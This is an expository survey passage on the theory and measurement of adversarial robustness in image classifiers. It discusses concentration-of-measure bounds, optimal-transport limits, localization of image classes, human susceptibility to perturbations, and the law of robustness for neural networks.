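More classes make the problem worse. With two equally common classes, a change of size L is guaranteed to be enough to fool the classifier on 68% of pictures, and with ten, on 89%. The guarantee is exact when the boundary is flat in the latent space and the smoothness condition holds with equality. Classifiers whose boundaries in that space are winding or fragmented are easier to fool.

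Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a single change can work against two classifiers at once. Suppose the classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of pictures, and neither gives any label to more than 1/2 − δ of them. Then the same bound, minus 2δ, holds for a change that alters both answers. To prove this, they take the region of pictures that neither classifier labels c, which has at least half of the probability, and expand it. Two classifiers that are each wrong 1% of the time disagree at most 2% of the time, so a change of size 3L alters both answers on at least 94% of pictures. This may explain why attacks built against one network often work on another.

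The theorem puts a ceiling on robustness, and trained networks were far below it. Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with d = 100, trained on CIFAR-10, to calculate that for any classifier, at least a quarter of pictures can be given a different label by a change of at most 10% of a picture's length. For an ordinary network with a 3.9% error rate, the corresponding figure was 0.02%. Adversarial training raised it to 0.2%, still 50 times below the ceiling. Part of this gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness. In the latent space, where smoothness does not matter, the ceiling was only about four to six times higher than the networks' results.

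The theorem holds for any classifier, including human vision, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes to most natural images would change people's answers too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. They do not claim to settle which is true. At d = 100, the upper bound on the length of the change is too large to conflict with what people can do, and a conflict would arise only for much larger d. The theorem would also not apply to a generator that uses a different function for each class, because such a generator is discontinuous at the class boundaries. Finally, the theorem bounds only the length of a change, and a person might easily notice a short one.

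### How cheaply one class can move onto another

Another approach is to work out how well the best possible classifier could do against an attacker, given the data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) considers two equally common classes and an attacker who can move any input by up to β. If a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are no more than 2β apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives only one answer at that point, so it can be right about at most one of the two pictures.

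The least possible error therefore depends on how many such pairs the data contain. With 1,000 pictures in each class, and 300 pairs that use each picture at most once, any classifier will fail on at least 300 of the 2,000 pictures, or 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues express this through an optimal transport cost C, the cheapest way of moving one class onto the other when a move of up to 2β is free and any longer move costs 1. In the example C is 0.7, the share left without a partner. They proved that the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack is exactly

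(1 − C) / 2

and that some classifier achieves it. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of such a formula.

This result holds even in low dimensions and even when the classifier makes no ordinary errors. For two round Gaussian classes whose centres are six standard deviations apart, the best classifier is wrong 0.13% of the time without an attacker. If an attacker can move inputs by one standard deviation, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3%, and it rises to 16% at two standard deviations. These figures are the same in 10 dimensions as in 10,000.

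Dimension matters again when the attacker's distance does not match the spread of the data. Suppose an input has 900 coordinates, each with an average of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the coordinates separates the classes well, again with 0.13% error. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.1 can subtract 0.1 from each coordinate in the first class and add 0.1 to each in the second. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Bhagoji and colleagues show that, in general, such an attacker can erase any feature smaller than the permitted change, even if many small features together are very informative.

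*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits from simpler facts about the classes. If moving one class onto the other takes an average distance W, an attacker with reach ε can force an error rate of at least (1 − W/ε)/2 on any classifier. With W = 2 and ε = 4, that is 25%. If nearly all of each class lies within a distance t of its centre, an attacker whose reach is at least the distance between the centres plus 2t can reduce every classifier almost to guessing. Both bounds require an attacker who can cover roughly the distance between the classes, so they apply to small changes only if the classes are close together.

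Researchers can calculate the limit on real data by pairing up the available images. Bhagoji and colleagues did this with 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks did worse than the limit required, and the gap grew with the attacker's reach. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training failed completely beyond an l2 reach of 1.5. For l-infinity changes, the classes were so well separated that the limit was of little interest.

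*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where looking at pairs of images is no longer enough to find the lowest possible error. Take three equally likely images from three classes. If the attacker can make any two of them coincide but not all three, the lowest possible error is 1/2. If the attacker can make all three coincide, it is 2/3. Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap between trained networks and the optimum than in the two-class case.

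The gap means something other than this limit kept those networks from doing better, but it does not prove that a robust and useful classifier exists. The optimal classifier for a fixed set of images can memorise them. A sample also contains fewer close pairs than the full distribution, so the calculated limit may be too optimistic. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the dimension.

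### A nearby boundary is not a nearby error

A perfect classifier can have adversarial examples under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, because it compares the classifier's answer for the perturbed point with the class of the original point. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues credit the theorem with removing a limitation of earlier theorems, which required an imperfect classifier. It does remove that requirement, but it shows that most inputs are near a point that gets a different answer, which may be correct, rather than near a point the classifier gets wrong, as the earlier theorems showed.

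To conclude that the classifier's changed answer is wrong, we would have to assume that the true label stays the same when x moves by ε. The theorem undermines that assumption because it holds for every labelling of the sphere or the cube, including the true one. If the true region of a class fills at most half of the space and V or U is small enough for the theorem to apply, then almost every point of the class is within ε of a point whose true label is different.

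The theorem can also be applied to human labels to test its assumptions. A change of length 2 to a CIFAR-10 picture could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter every value by about 0.04. If people would still recognise at least 90% of the pictures in a class after any change of that length, and unrecognisable pictures count as having a separate label, then the peak density U of the class must be more than 3 million. Otherwise the theorem would imply that more than 10% of the pictures have a differently labelled neighbour. So the theorem cannot guarantee that small changes will alter a classifier's labels wherever human labels are stable under those changes.

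The generator theorem works the same way. One of the two classifiers in Fawzi and colleagues' transfer result could be the true labelling. For most pictures, some small change then alters both an accurate classifier's answer and the true label. If there are only two classes and the classifier was right before the change, it is still right afterwards. With more classes, the new answer and the new label might differ, but the theorem doesn't require them to.

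The transport bounds also count failures to recover the original label, which is the wrong measure for an evaluator that has to grade the text it receives. A picture halfway between a 3 and a 7 may not have a correct label. In the example with 900 coordinates, the attacked inputs contain no information about which class they came from, so a classifier that fails on half of them has not misjudged anything in the input.

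Real errors lie in the gap between the classifier's boundary and the true one. Making a classifier robust need not widen that gap much. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that if classifiers can be arbitrarily complex, training one to resist changes of size ε moves its regions a distance of at most order √ε from those of the best ordinary classifier, or order ε if the best classifier is regular enough. Whether most inputs are close to an error then depends on how much probability lies in the gap and how the data are spread around it. The probability in the gap is the classifier's ordinary error rate, which the first family of theorems relies on.

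## Do real images satisfy the theorems' assumptions?

The theorems about error regions require a concentrated distribution of inputs, and the theorems about boundaries require classes whose density is not too high anywhere. Having many dimensions guarantees neither condition. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 4, a digit grows from 784 pixels to 12,544 but looks the same.

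Enlarging the digits multiplies every l2 distance between them by b, because each difference between two pixels now counts b² times. It also multiplies the best possible robustness by b. Suppose b is 4 and a classifier for the small digits withstands changes of length 1. A classifier for the large digits can average each block back into a single pixel and then apply the small-digit classifier. Averaging makes any change at least four times shorter, so this classifier withstands changes of length 4. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of length 4 on the large digits can classify small ones by enlarging them first, and it then withstands changes of length 1. Relative to the distances between images, the limit on robustness is therefore the same in 12,544 dimensions as in 784. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the data distribution, not the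 dimension.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this experiment too simple to settle the matter. Copying pixels adds no information, whereas a sharper photograph contains new detail. The answer for real images depends on how much of the space each class fills and how far apart the classes are.

### When a robust classifier can exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what a data distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. They use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a classifier fails on an input if there is an adversarial example within ε of it.

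Their first theorem is that if a classifier fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class is localized, meaning that at least 1 − δ of that class lies in a set of volume at most C · e^(−nε). Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels as that class.

The proof starts from a failure rate that averages at most δ over the classes, so some class has a failure rate of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier gives this class's label. An input from this class is safe only if every point within ε of it is in A. At least 1 − δ of the class must therefore lie in the core of A, the part at least ε from its edge.

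In high dimensions, the core contains very little of the volume. Peeling a layer 0.1 thick off a ball of radius 1 leaves 73% of the volume in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10^140 in 3,072 dimensions. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a close relative of the isoperimetric inequality, implies that removing a layer of thickness ε from a region of any shape inside the n-dimensional unit ball leaves at most a share (1 − ε)^n of the region's volume.

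The localization condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Pal and colleagues assume that no permitted change takes an input outside the unit ball. That assumption alone confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has an exponentially small share of the unit ball's volume. They infer from the robustness of human vision that natural images are probably localized. That is plausible, but localization this weak is not much evidence that a robust classifier exists.

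Their second theorem gives a sufficient condition for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose each class has a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability is within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of inputs (3% if δ = 1% and γ = 2%). It assigns a point to a class if the point is within ε of that class's set and more than ε from all the others. If an input is in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the other classes' sets, no move of length ε can change its label.

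This second proof relies only on the separation between classes, not on the volume of the sets. Localization matters indirectly, because classes that fill much of a high-dimensional space cannot be far apart.

Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere with two equally common classes. Points in the first class surround the north pole, at distances uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier with its boundary 0.1 from the pole makes no errors. If an attacker can move inputs by 0.01, the classifier fails on the tenth of the first class nearest the boundary. It almost never fails on the second class, because nearly all of those points are near the equator. The overall failure rate is about 5%, whether the sphere has 100 dimensions or 100,000. The theorem from Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here because the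 density of the first class has no upper limit.

### How far apart are classes of pictures?

Pal and colleagues argue that real image classes are well separated, because a small change to a picture of a dog does not produce a picture of a cat. They add that the sets of dog and cat pictures may have very complicated shapes. In that case, a robust classifier could exist but be very hard to find.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the gaps between classes. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 0.21 apart in l-infinity distance. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker would have to change both pictures by more than three times that amount to make them identical. Yang and colleagues proved that when data have such gaps, a classifier can be both accurate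 and robust.

These measurements are limited because a single pixel can put two pictures far apart in l-infinity distance, and because a larger sample would contain closer pairs. But the gap is wide enough that overlap between the classes probably doesn't explain most of the failures on CIFAR-10.

Localized data can also leave more room for adversarial examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat each class as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. The codimension is the difference between the two dimensions. If a class of CIFAR-10 pictures formed a 50-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space, the codimension would be 3,022, so 3,022 independent directions would lead off the surface at every point.

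To withstand changes of length ε, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the surface, a region that has all 3,072 dimensions. Training pictures lie only on the surface, so a network can classify every one of them correctly and still be wrong a short distance away. Errors off the surface have zero probability under the data distribution, so the theorems about error regions do not apply to them. With the enlarged digits, for example, averaging each block removes every change that leads off the surface, but a network can fit the training data without learning to average.

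Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that a classifier cannot always be as robust as possible under two distance measures at once. On concentric spheres, the best boundary against l2 changes lies halfway between the spheres, while the best one against l-infinity changes comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. For radii of 1 and 1.3 in about 500 dimensions, their formula puts the l-infinity boundary about 0.03 from the inner sphere at its closest, compared with 0.15 for the halfway boundary. They use this to explain why an MNIST network trained to resist l-infinity changes fell to 35% accuracy under l2 attacks.

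### Measuring concentration from samples

To apply the theorems about error regions to pictures, we need to know how little a set of pictures can grow when it is expanded to include nearby ones. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of pictures, its lowest possible adversarial risk is the size, after expansion, of the 5% set that grows least.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, showed how to estimate this number from a sample of pictures. Nobody can check every possible set, so they searched simpler families of sets. For l-infinity changes, they covered the densest clusters of pictures with boxes and took everything outside them as the error region. For l2 changes, they built the error region from balls. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of shapes and pictures grow together.

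With limited data, the search can miss the set that grows least and so underestimate how much robustness is possible. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tested the box method on Gaussian data for which they could calculate the right answer. An error region with 5% of the data should grow to about 26%, but the box method's region grew to 90%. Their method, which searches half-spaces, gave 26.4%.

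Prescott and colleagues then applied half-spaces to images. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255, they found an error region that grew from 5.2% to only 6.3%, while the earlier method's grew to 18.1%. A classifier with their error region would be right on 93.7% of images under attack. They conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on the image datasets they tested.

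Real pictures behave differently from random ones because their pixels tend to be bright or dark together. For example, a classifier might be wrong only on the darkest 5% of pictures. Changing every pixel value by up to 0.031 changes average brightness by at most 0.031. If the 3,072 values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, average brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.005, so an attacker could darken almost any picture enough to cause an error. Average brightness varies much more among photographs, so the attacker can succeed only with those that are already nearly dark enough.

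Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the earlier estimates rely on error regions unlike those of real classifiers. They show that for two Gaussian classes, the error region that grows least is on the far side of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. Trained classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

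They therefore searched only for error regions made up of pictures that people find ambiguous. They used CIFAR-10H, which contains many people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. A picture's uncertainty score is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% choose the official label, "cat", and 25% choose "dog", the score is 0.55. The average score was below 0.1 for all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that the most robust networks got wrong.

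Requiring an average score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit from 90% to about 82% for a classifier with an 8% error rate. Zhang and Evans again searched with boxes, so the true limit for such classifiers could be higher. The best network at the time classified 66% of images correctly under attack.

| Pictures and permitted change | Source of the estimate | Errors without attack | Estimated limit on accuracy under attack | Accuracy of a leading network at the time |
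|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.35% | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, l2 1.5 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.08% | 97.9% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 70.8% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, any error region | Zhang and Evans | 8% | 90% | 66% |
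| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, ambiguous pictures only | Zhang and Evans | 8% | 82% | 66% |

Ambiguous pictures explain little of the remaining gap. When Zhang and Evans let one network skip the 2% of pictures with the most uncertain labels, its accuracy under attack rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%, because nearly all of its failures were on other pictures.

None of these estimates proves that a classifier with the estimated robustness can be trained. Each estimate describes a set of errors, and building a classifier that makes exactly those errors would require knowing the right answer for every other input.

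### The same pictures at higher resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are very small, and comparing them with larger photographs changes the subject matter along with the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the same pictures to several sizes. They used three collections:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed;
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
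- ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated pictures, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

To measure localization, they rotate the axes to follow the directions in which a class's pictures vary most, then find the smallest box that holds all of those pictures. They summarize the box's volume by a number λ, defined so that the volume is e^(−λn). A typical side of the box then has length e^(−λ), on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

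For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. A typical side therefore shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

These values make the theorem for the cube useless. A class that fits in such a box has a peak density of at least e^(λn). For the bound to guarantee anything in so many dimensions, the mean squared change per pixel value must be about λ/π or more. At λ = 0.80, that means changing a typical pixel value by about 0.5, which would destroy the picture. The attacks in the study mostly needed changes of 0.01 or less.

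The box is only a rough guide to the shape of a class. It can be far larger than the region its pictures occupy, which would make the class even more localized than λ indicates. It can also be too small, because a few hundred photographs do not show everything a class can contain. A 96 × 96 pixel picture consists of 27,648 numbers, and the box has no volume unless there are more pictures than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 versions of each class's pictures by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. For VegSeed, they made 100 new versions of each of 300 photographs. The width of the box in many directions may therefore reflect these edits more than the real variety of seeds. The researchers describe the extra pictures as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class.

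Some of the rise in λ would also be expected with any sharper picture, because neighbouring pixels become more alike and the box gets thinner. The enlarged MNIST digits are an extreme case. They have a volume of zero and an infinite λ, but are no easier or harder to classify robustly than the originals. In VegSeed, λ for the whole collection rose from 0.43 to 2.31, so most of the increase was common to all classes. The box also does not measure the distance between classes, which the sufficient condition requires.

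Because the theorems could not predict the outcome, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks. These covered every combination of four network designs, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, three image collections, and four kinds of training or defence: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

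Attacks needed smaller changes at higher resolution. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB. On VegSeed, the typical change in a pixel value therefore fell from 0.026 to 0.007. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at the highest resolution. On Food-30 at 64 × 64, it raised the mean squared change needed to fool the ResNet-50 network by a factor of 23.

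The total l2 length of the changes, however, rose from about 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. The new lengths were between 1.3 and 2.7 times the old ones. If the pictures had merely been enlarged, as the MNIST digits were, a network that averaged the copied pixels would have needed changes 6.25 times as long.

The averaging argument also shows that most of this lost robustness was avoidable. A classifier could shrink each 400 × 400 picture to 64 × 64 by averaging and pass it to the network trained at that size. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so this combination would be roughly as robust per pixel as the smaller network. On VegSeed, that is about 15 times better than the best network trained at 400 × 400. However, averaging removes fine detail, which lowers ordinary accuracy and probably matters most for ResynthDB, where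 the traces an image generator leaves can be very faint. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks, but the averaging argument suggests that dimension alone cannot be the cause.

They also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. They proved that on the cube, reaching a chosen label requires only a limited extra distance, which becomes negligible relative to the whole change as n grows. For a label that covers at least a fifteenth of the cube, the theorem's extra distance is about 0.93. The theorem assumes the same limit on density as the untargeted one, so it also provides no guarantee for localized pictures.

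In the experiments, targeted attacks needed larger changes to the image than untargeted attacks but were still practical. On VegSeed, the mean squared change, averaged over the target labels, was 3.8 times that of untargeted attacks at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, but rose slightly overall on ResynthDB.

### Do small changes fool people?

Pal and colleagues start from the apparent conflict between the theorems and the robustness of human vision, though they note that this robustness is imperfect.

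In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. The changes, designed to fool neural networks, also made people choose the wrong category more often.

Later experiments found effects without such a strict time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, and people could still recognise what the pictures showed.

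Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, found much stronger effects. Changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same length designed with adversarially trained networks often made people report a different category, including one the researchers had chosen in advance.

These experiments may underestimate how easily small changes can affect people. Nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain, so researchers search with a network instead and may miss the most effective changes. But ordinary networks fail after changes that barely affect human judgments, so most of their errors can't be excused on the grounds that people make them too.

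The results on people also make it harder to say which label is correct. If a small change to an image makes most people see a different object, a classifier that changes its answer in the same way has arguably made no mistake.

### How robust are the best image classifiers?

Accuracy under attack on the standard CIFAR-10 test, which allows changes of up to 8/255, has risen steadily but slowly. A leading network scored 47% in 2018, and the best one scored 66% in 2021. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by training larger networks on more generated data. On ImageNet, where the usual test allows changes of only 4/255, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported just under 60% in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*.

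Bartoldson and colleagues projected that with further scaling, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack would plateau at about 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. These ill-fitting labels explain part of the shortfall from 100%, but not the difference between 74% and 90%. The measured concentration of CIFAR-10 is too weak to explain that difference either.

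## Do neural networks add weaknesses of their own, and can search find them?

The measurements on CIFAR-10 allow for classifiers much more robust than any yet trained, so some of the weakness must come from the networks or from how they learn. The best-known explanation starts with a weighted sum.

### Many tiny changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a label by the sign of the total. Suppose an input has 10,000 values, every weight is +1 or −1, and the classifier subtracts the average total so that totals are centred on 0. If the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √10,000 = 25.

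An attacker who knows the weights can change every value by 0.01, raising those with positive weights and lowering the others. Each change adds 0.01 to the total, and together they add 100, or four standard deviations, which is enough to turn almost any negative total positive. If the attacker instead picks each direction by coin toss, most of the effects cancel and the total typically moves by about 1. The two alterations are the same size under the l2 and l-infinity distances, but the first has 100 times the effect.

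That factor of 100 is √n, where n is the number of input values. Bastounis and colleagues report a proof that linear and quadratic classifiers are more robust to random changes than to worst-case ones by a factor proportional to √n. They warn that testing a system only with random changes is therefore not enough.

A linear classifier is fragile when it relies on many directions in which the data hardly vary, not simply because it is linear. If all the weights are +1, for example, the total measures brightness, which varies so much among real photographs that the same attack would change few labels.

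Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear to share this weakness. Their fast gradient sign method, which produced the altered panda, computes the network's gradient only once. A maxout network, one kind of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the inputs the method produced, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation.

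*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. The networks it examined are linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the borders. If the linear explanation held exactly, an input and its altered version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones. There were also more borders along the attack direction than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result shows that a network is not a single linear function over the length of an attack. But if the slope changes only a little at each border, thousands of small effects can still add up across many regions.

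### Networks with random weights

The linear calculation also suggests why a network might be fragile before training. Bastounis and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier whose weights w are random. If an input x has n values and n is large, w is almost perpendicular to x, so the weighted sum is only about 1/√n of its largest possible value for vectors of those lengths. Moving x along the direction of w by about 1/√n of x's length is then enough to change the sum's sign. For n = 10,000, that is 1% of x's length.

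Researchers have extended this to deep networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) summarises their work. Daniely and Shacham proved that adversarial examples exist in random networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Their proof required each layer to be narrower than the one before, and they showed that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the examples. Following work by Bubeck and colleagues, Bartlett and colleagues required only that no layer be exponentially wider than another, and proved that a single gradient step is enough. Montanari and Wu removed the condition on width.

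Daniely's own proof again uses the isoperimetric inequality, but applies it to the weights instead of the data. If a network's activation functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the output, then half of the rotated copies of an input x give a positive output and half a negative one (ignoring outputs of exactly 0). By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly every copy is therefore close to copies of both kinds. Rotating the input of a random network has the same effect as drawing different random weights, so x is as likely as any of its copies to be close to an input whose output has the opposite sign. This holds for every x, however the data are distributed.

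For an ordinary fully connected network, the theorem implies that, with at least 99% probability over the weights, some change of at most 13/√(n − 2) of the input's length reverses the output. This limit is about 3.4% for a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, and about 23% for a CIFAR-10 picture.

The theorem also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, but for these the relevant dimension is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three values per position, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a standard image network. Daniely's method also gives no way to find the change.

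All of these results use the prediction-change definition, because a random network has no task and so cannot be wrong. They explain why a network may be fragile when training begins, but training could in principle remove the fragility.

### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

Training often leaves the weakness in place. Daniely cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. For example, the quadratic network on concentric spheres could represent a perfect rule, but ordinary training moved it away from that rule even when it started there.

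Bastounis and colleagues describe two theorems about when a robust network exists but training may not produce it. In the first, they construct data for which the perfectly accurate networks of a given design include both robust and fragile ones. A robust network and a fragile one can have almost identical weights. Neither test accuracy nor a rough inspection of the weights can distinguish them.

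The second theorem concerns networks of a fixed depth and layer size. For some data with well-separated classes, every accurate network of that size is fragile, although a larger network can be both accurate and robust. Both theorems rely on specially constructed data, so they show that such fragility can occur but not how often.

Finding a robust classifier may also take too much computation. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) describe two results by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* Under mild conditions, if a robust classifier exists, a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify one. For some problems, however, no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find one. This could explain some of the unused room for robustness on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown that image classification is such a problem.

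### The law of robustness

Network size also matters when the training labels contain noise, as human ratings do. In this part, n is the number of training examples, d is the dimension of an input, and p is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a network fits its training labels more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness sets a minimum for its Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its output changes anywhere. As *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* states it,

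L ≳ ε · √(nd/p)

where ε measures how far below the noise level the fit goes, and the symbol ≳ hides a constant and a logarithm. Inputs have a typical length of about 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1.

Fitting the data takes roughly n parameters, but also keeping the Lipschitz constant L near 1 takes on the order of nd. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, nd is about 150 million. If the factors omitted from these estimates were 1, a network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant about 10 times as high.

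The proof relies on concentration of measure. When inputs come from a sufficiently concentrated distribution, a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data, usually gives outputs within about L/√d of its average. This limits how closely it can fit random noise in the labels. Its correlation with the noise, averaged over n examples, is typically around L/√(nd), whereas fitting the noise requires a correlation of about ε. The chance that it reaches ε is roughly e^(−ε²nd/L²), leaving out constants.

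Training chooses the function after seeing the data, but a network with p parameters of limited size can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring a logarithm. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the noise, p must be at least about ε²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

The limit on parameter size matters because very large weights allow many more functions. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, notes that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. He proved that two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units obey it up to a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited weights. At a typical point where one unit bends the function, no other unit does, so nothing can cancel the bend. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has no bend sharper than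 2L, however large the weights. Shmalo also constructed a smooth fit with 2n units for well-separated data in high dimensions. It takes about 2n × d parameters, where d is the input dimension, so the law's estimate is close to correct for such data.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* relaxes other assumptions. The same rate holds under a weaker form of concentration if the network is not too large for the amount of data. It also holds when the training examples form a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before. For a mixture of different kinds of data, the law depends on how concentrated the components are on average, not on the least concentrated one. The lower bounds in these theorems include a factor of 1/512 that nobody has tried to improve, so they are more useful for showing how steepness scales than for calculating it for a particular network.

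Without concentration, the bound loses its factor of d. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* cites a result by Wu, Huang and Zhang that, for arbitrary data in a bounded region, guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about ε√(n/p). If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the relevant d may be the dimension of that surface. If pictures had only 20 effective dimensions, the estimated number of parameters for CIFAR-10 would fall from 150 million to one million.

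Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Bombari and colleagues, whose work the same paper reviews, found that one simple type of model stays fragile however many parameters it has, while another becomes robust once its number of parameters, p, reaches about nd.

### Steep scores and nearby boundaries

The law concerns functions that output a number, and it does not transfer easily to classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by 1,000 makes them 1,000 times steeper without changing any label. The paper instead uses the average distance from an input to the classifier's boundary. For classifiers that fit noisy labels, it proves under a concentration assumption that this distance is at most of order 1/√d when there are about as many parameters as examples, and that keeping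 the distance from shrinking with d requires about nd parameters.

This adds little when each of two labels covers a fair share of a concentrated distribution, because the isoperimetric argument already limits the average distance to the boundary to order 1/√d for a classifier of any size. The parameter count matters in other cases, such as when nearly all inputs share one label and the classifier has memorised scattered exceptions. In experiments by von Berg and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks did have larger average distances to the boundary, and those distances rose along with test accuracy.

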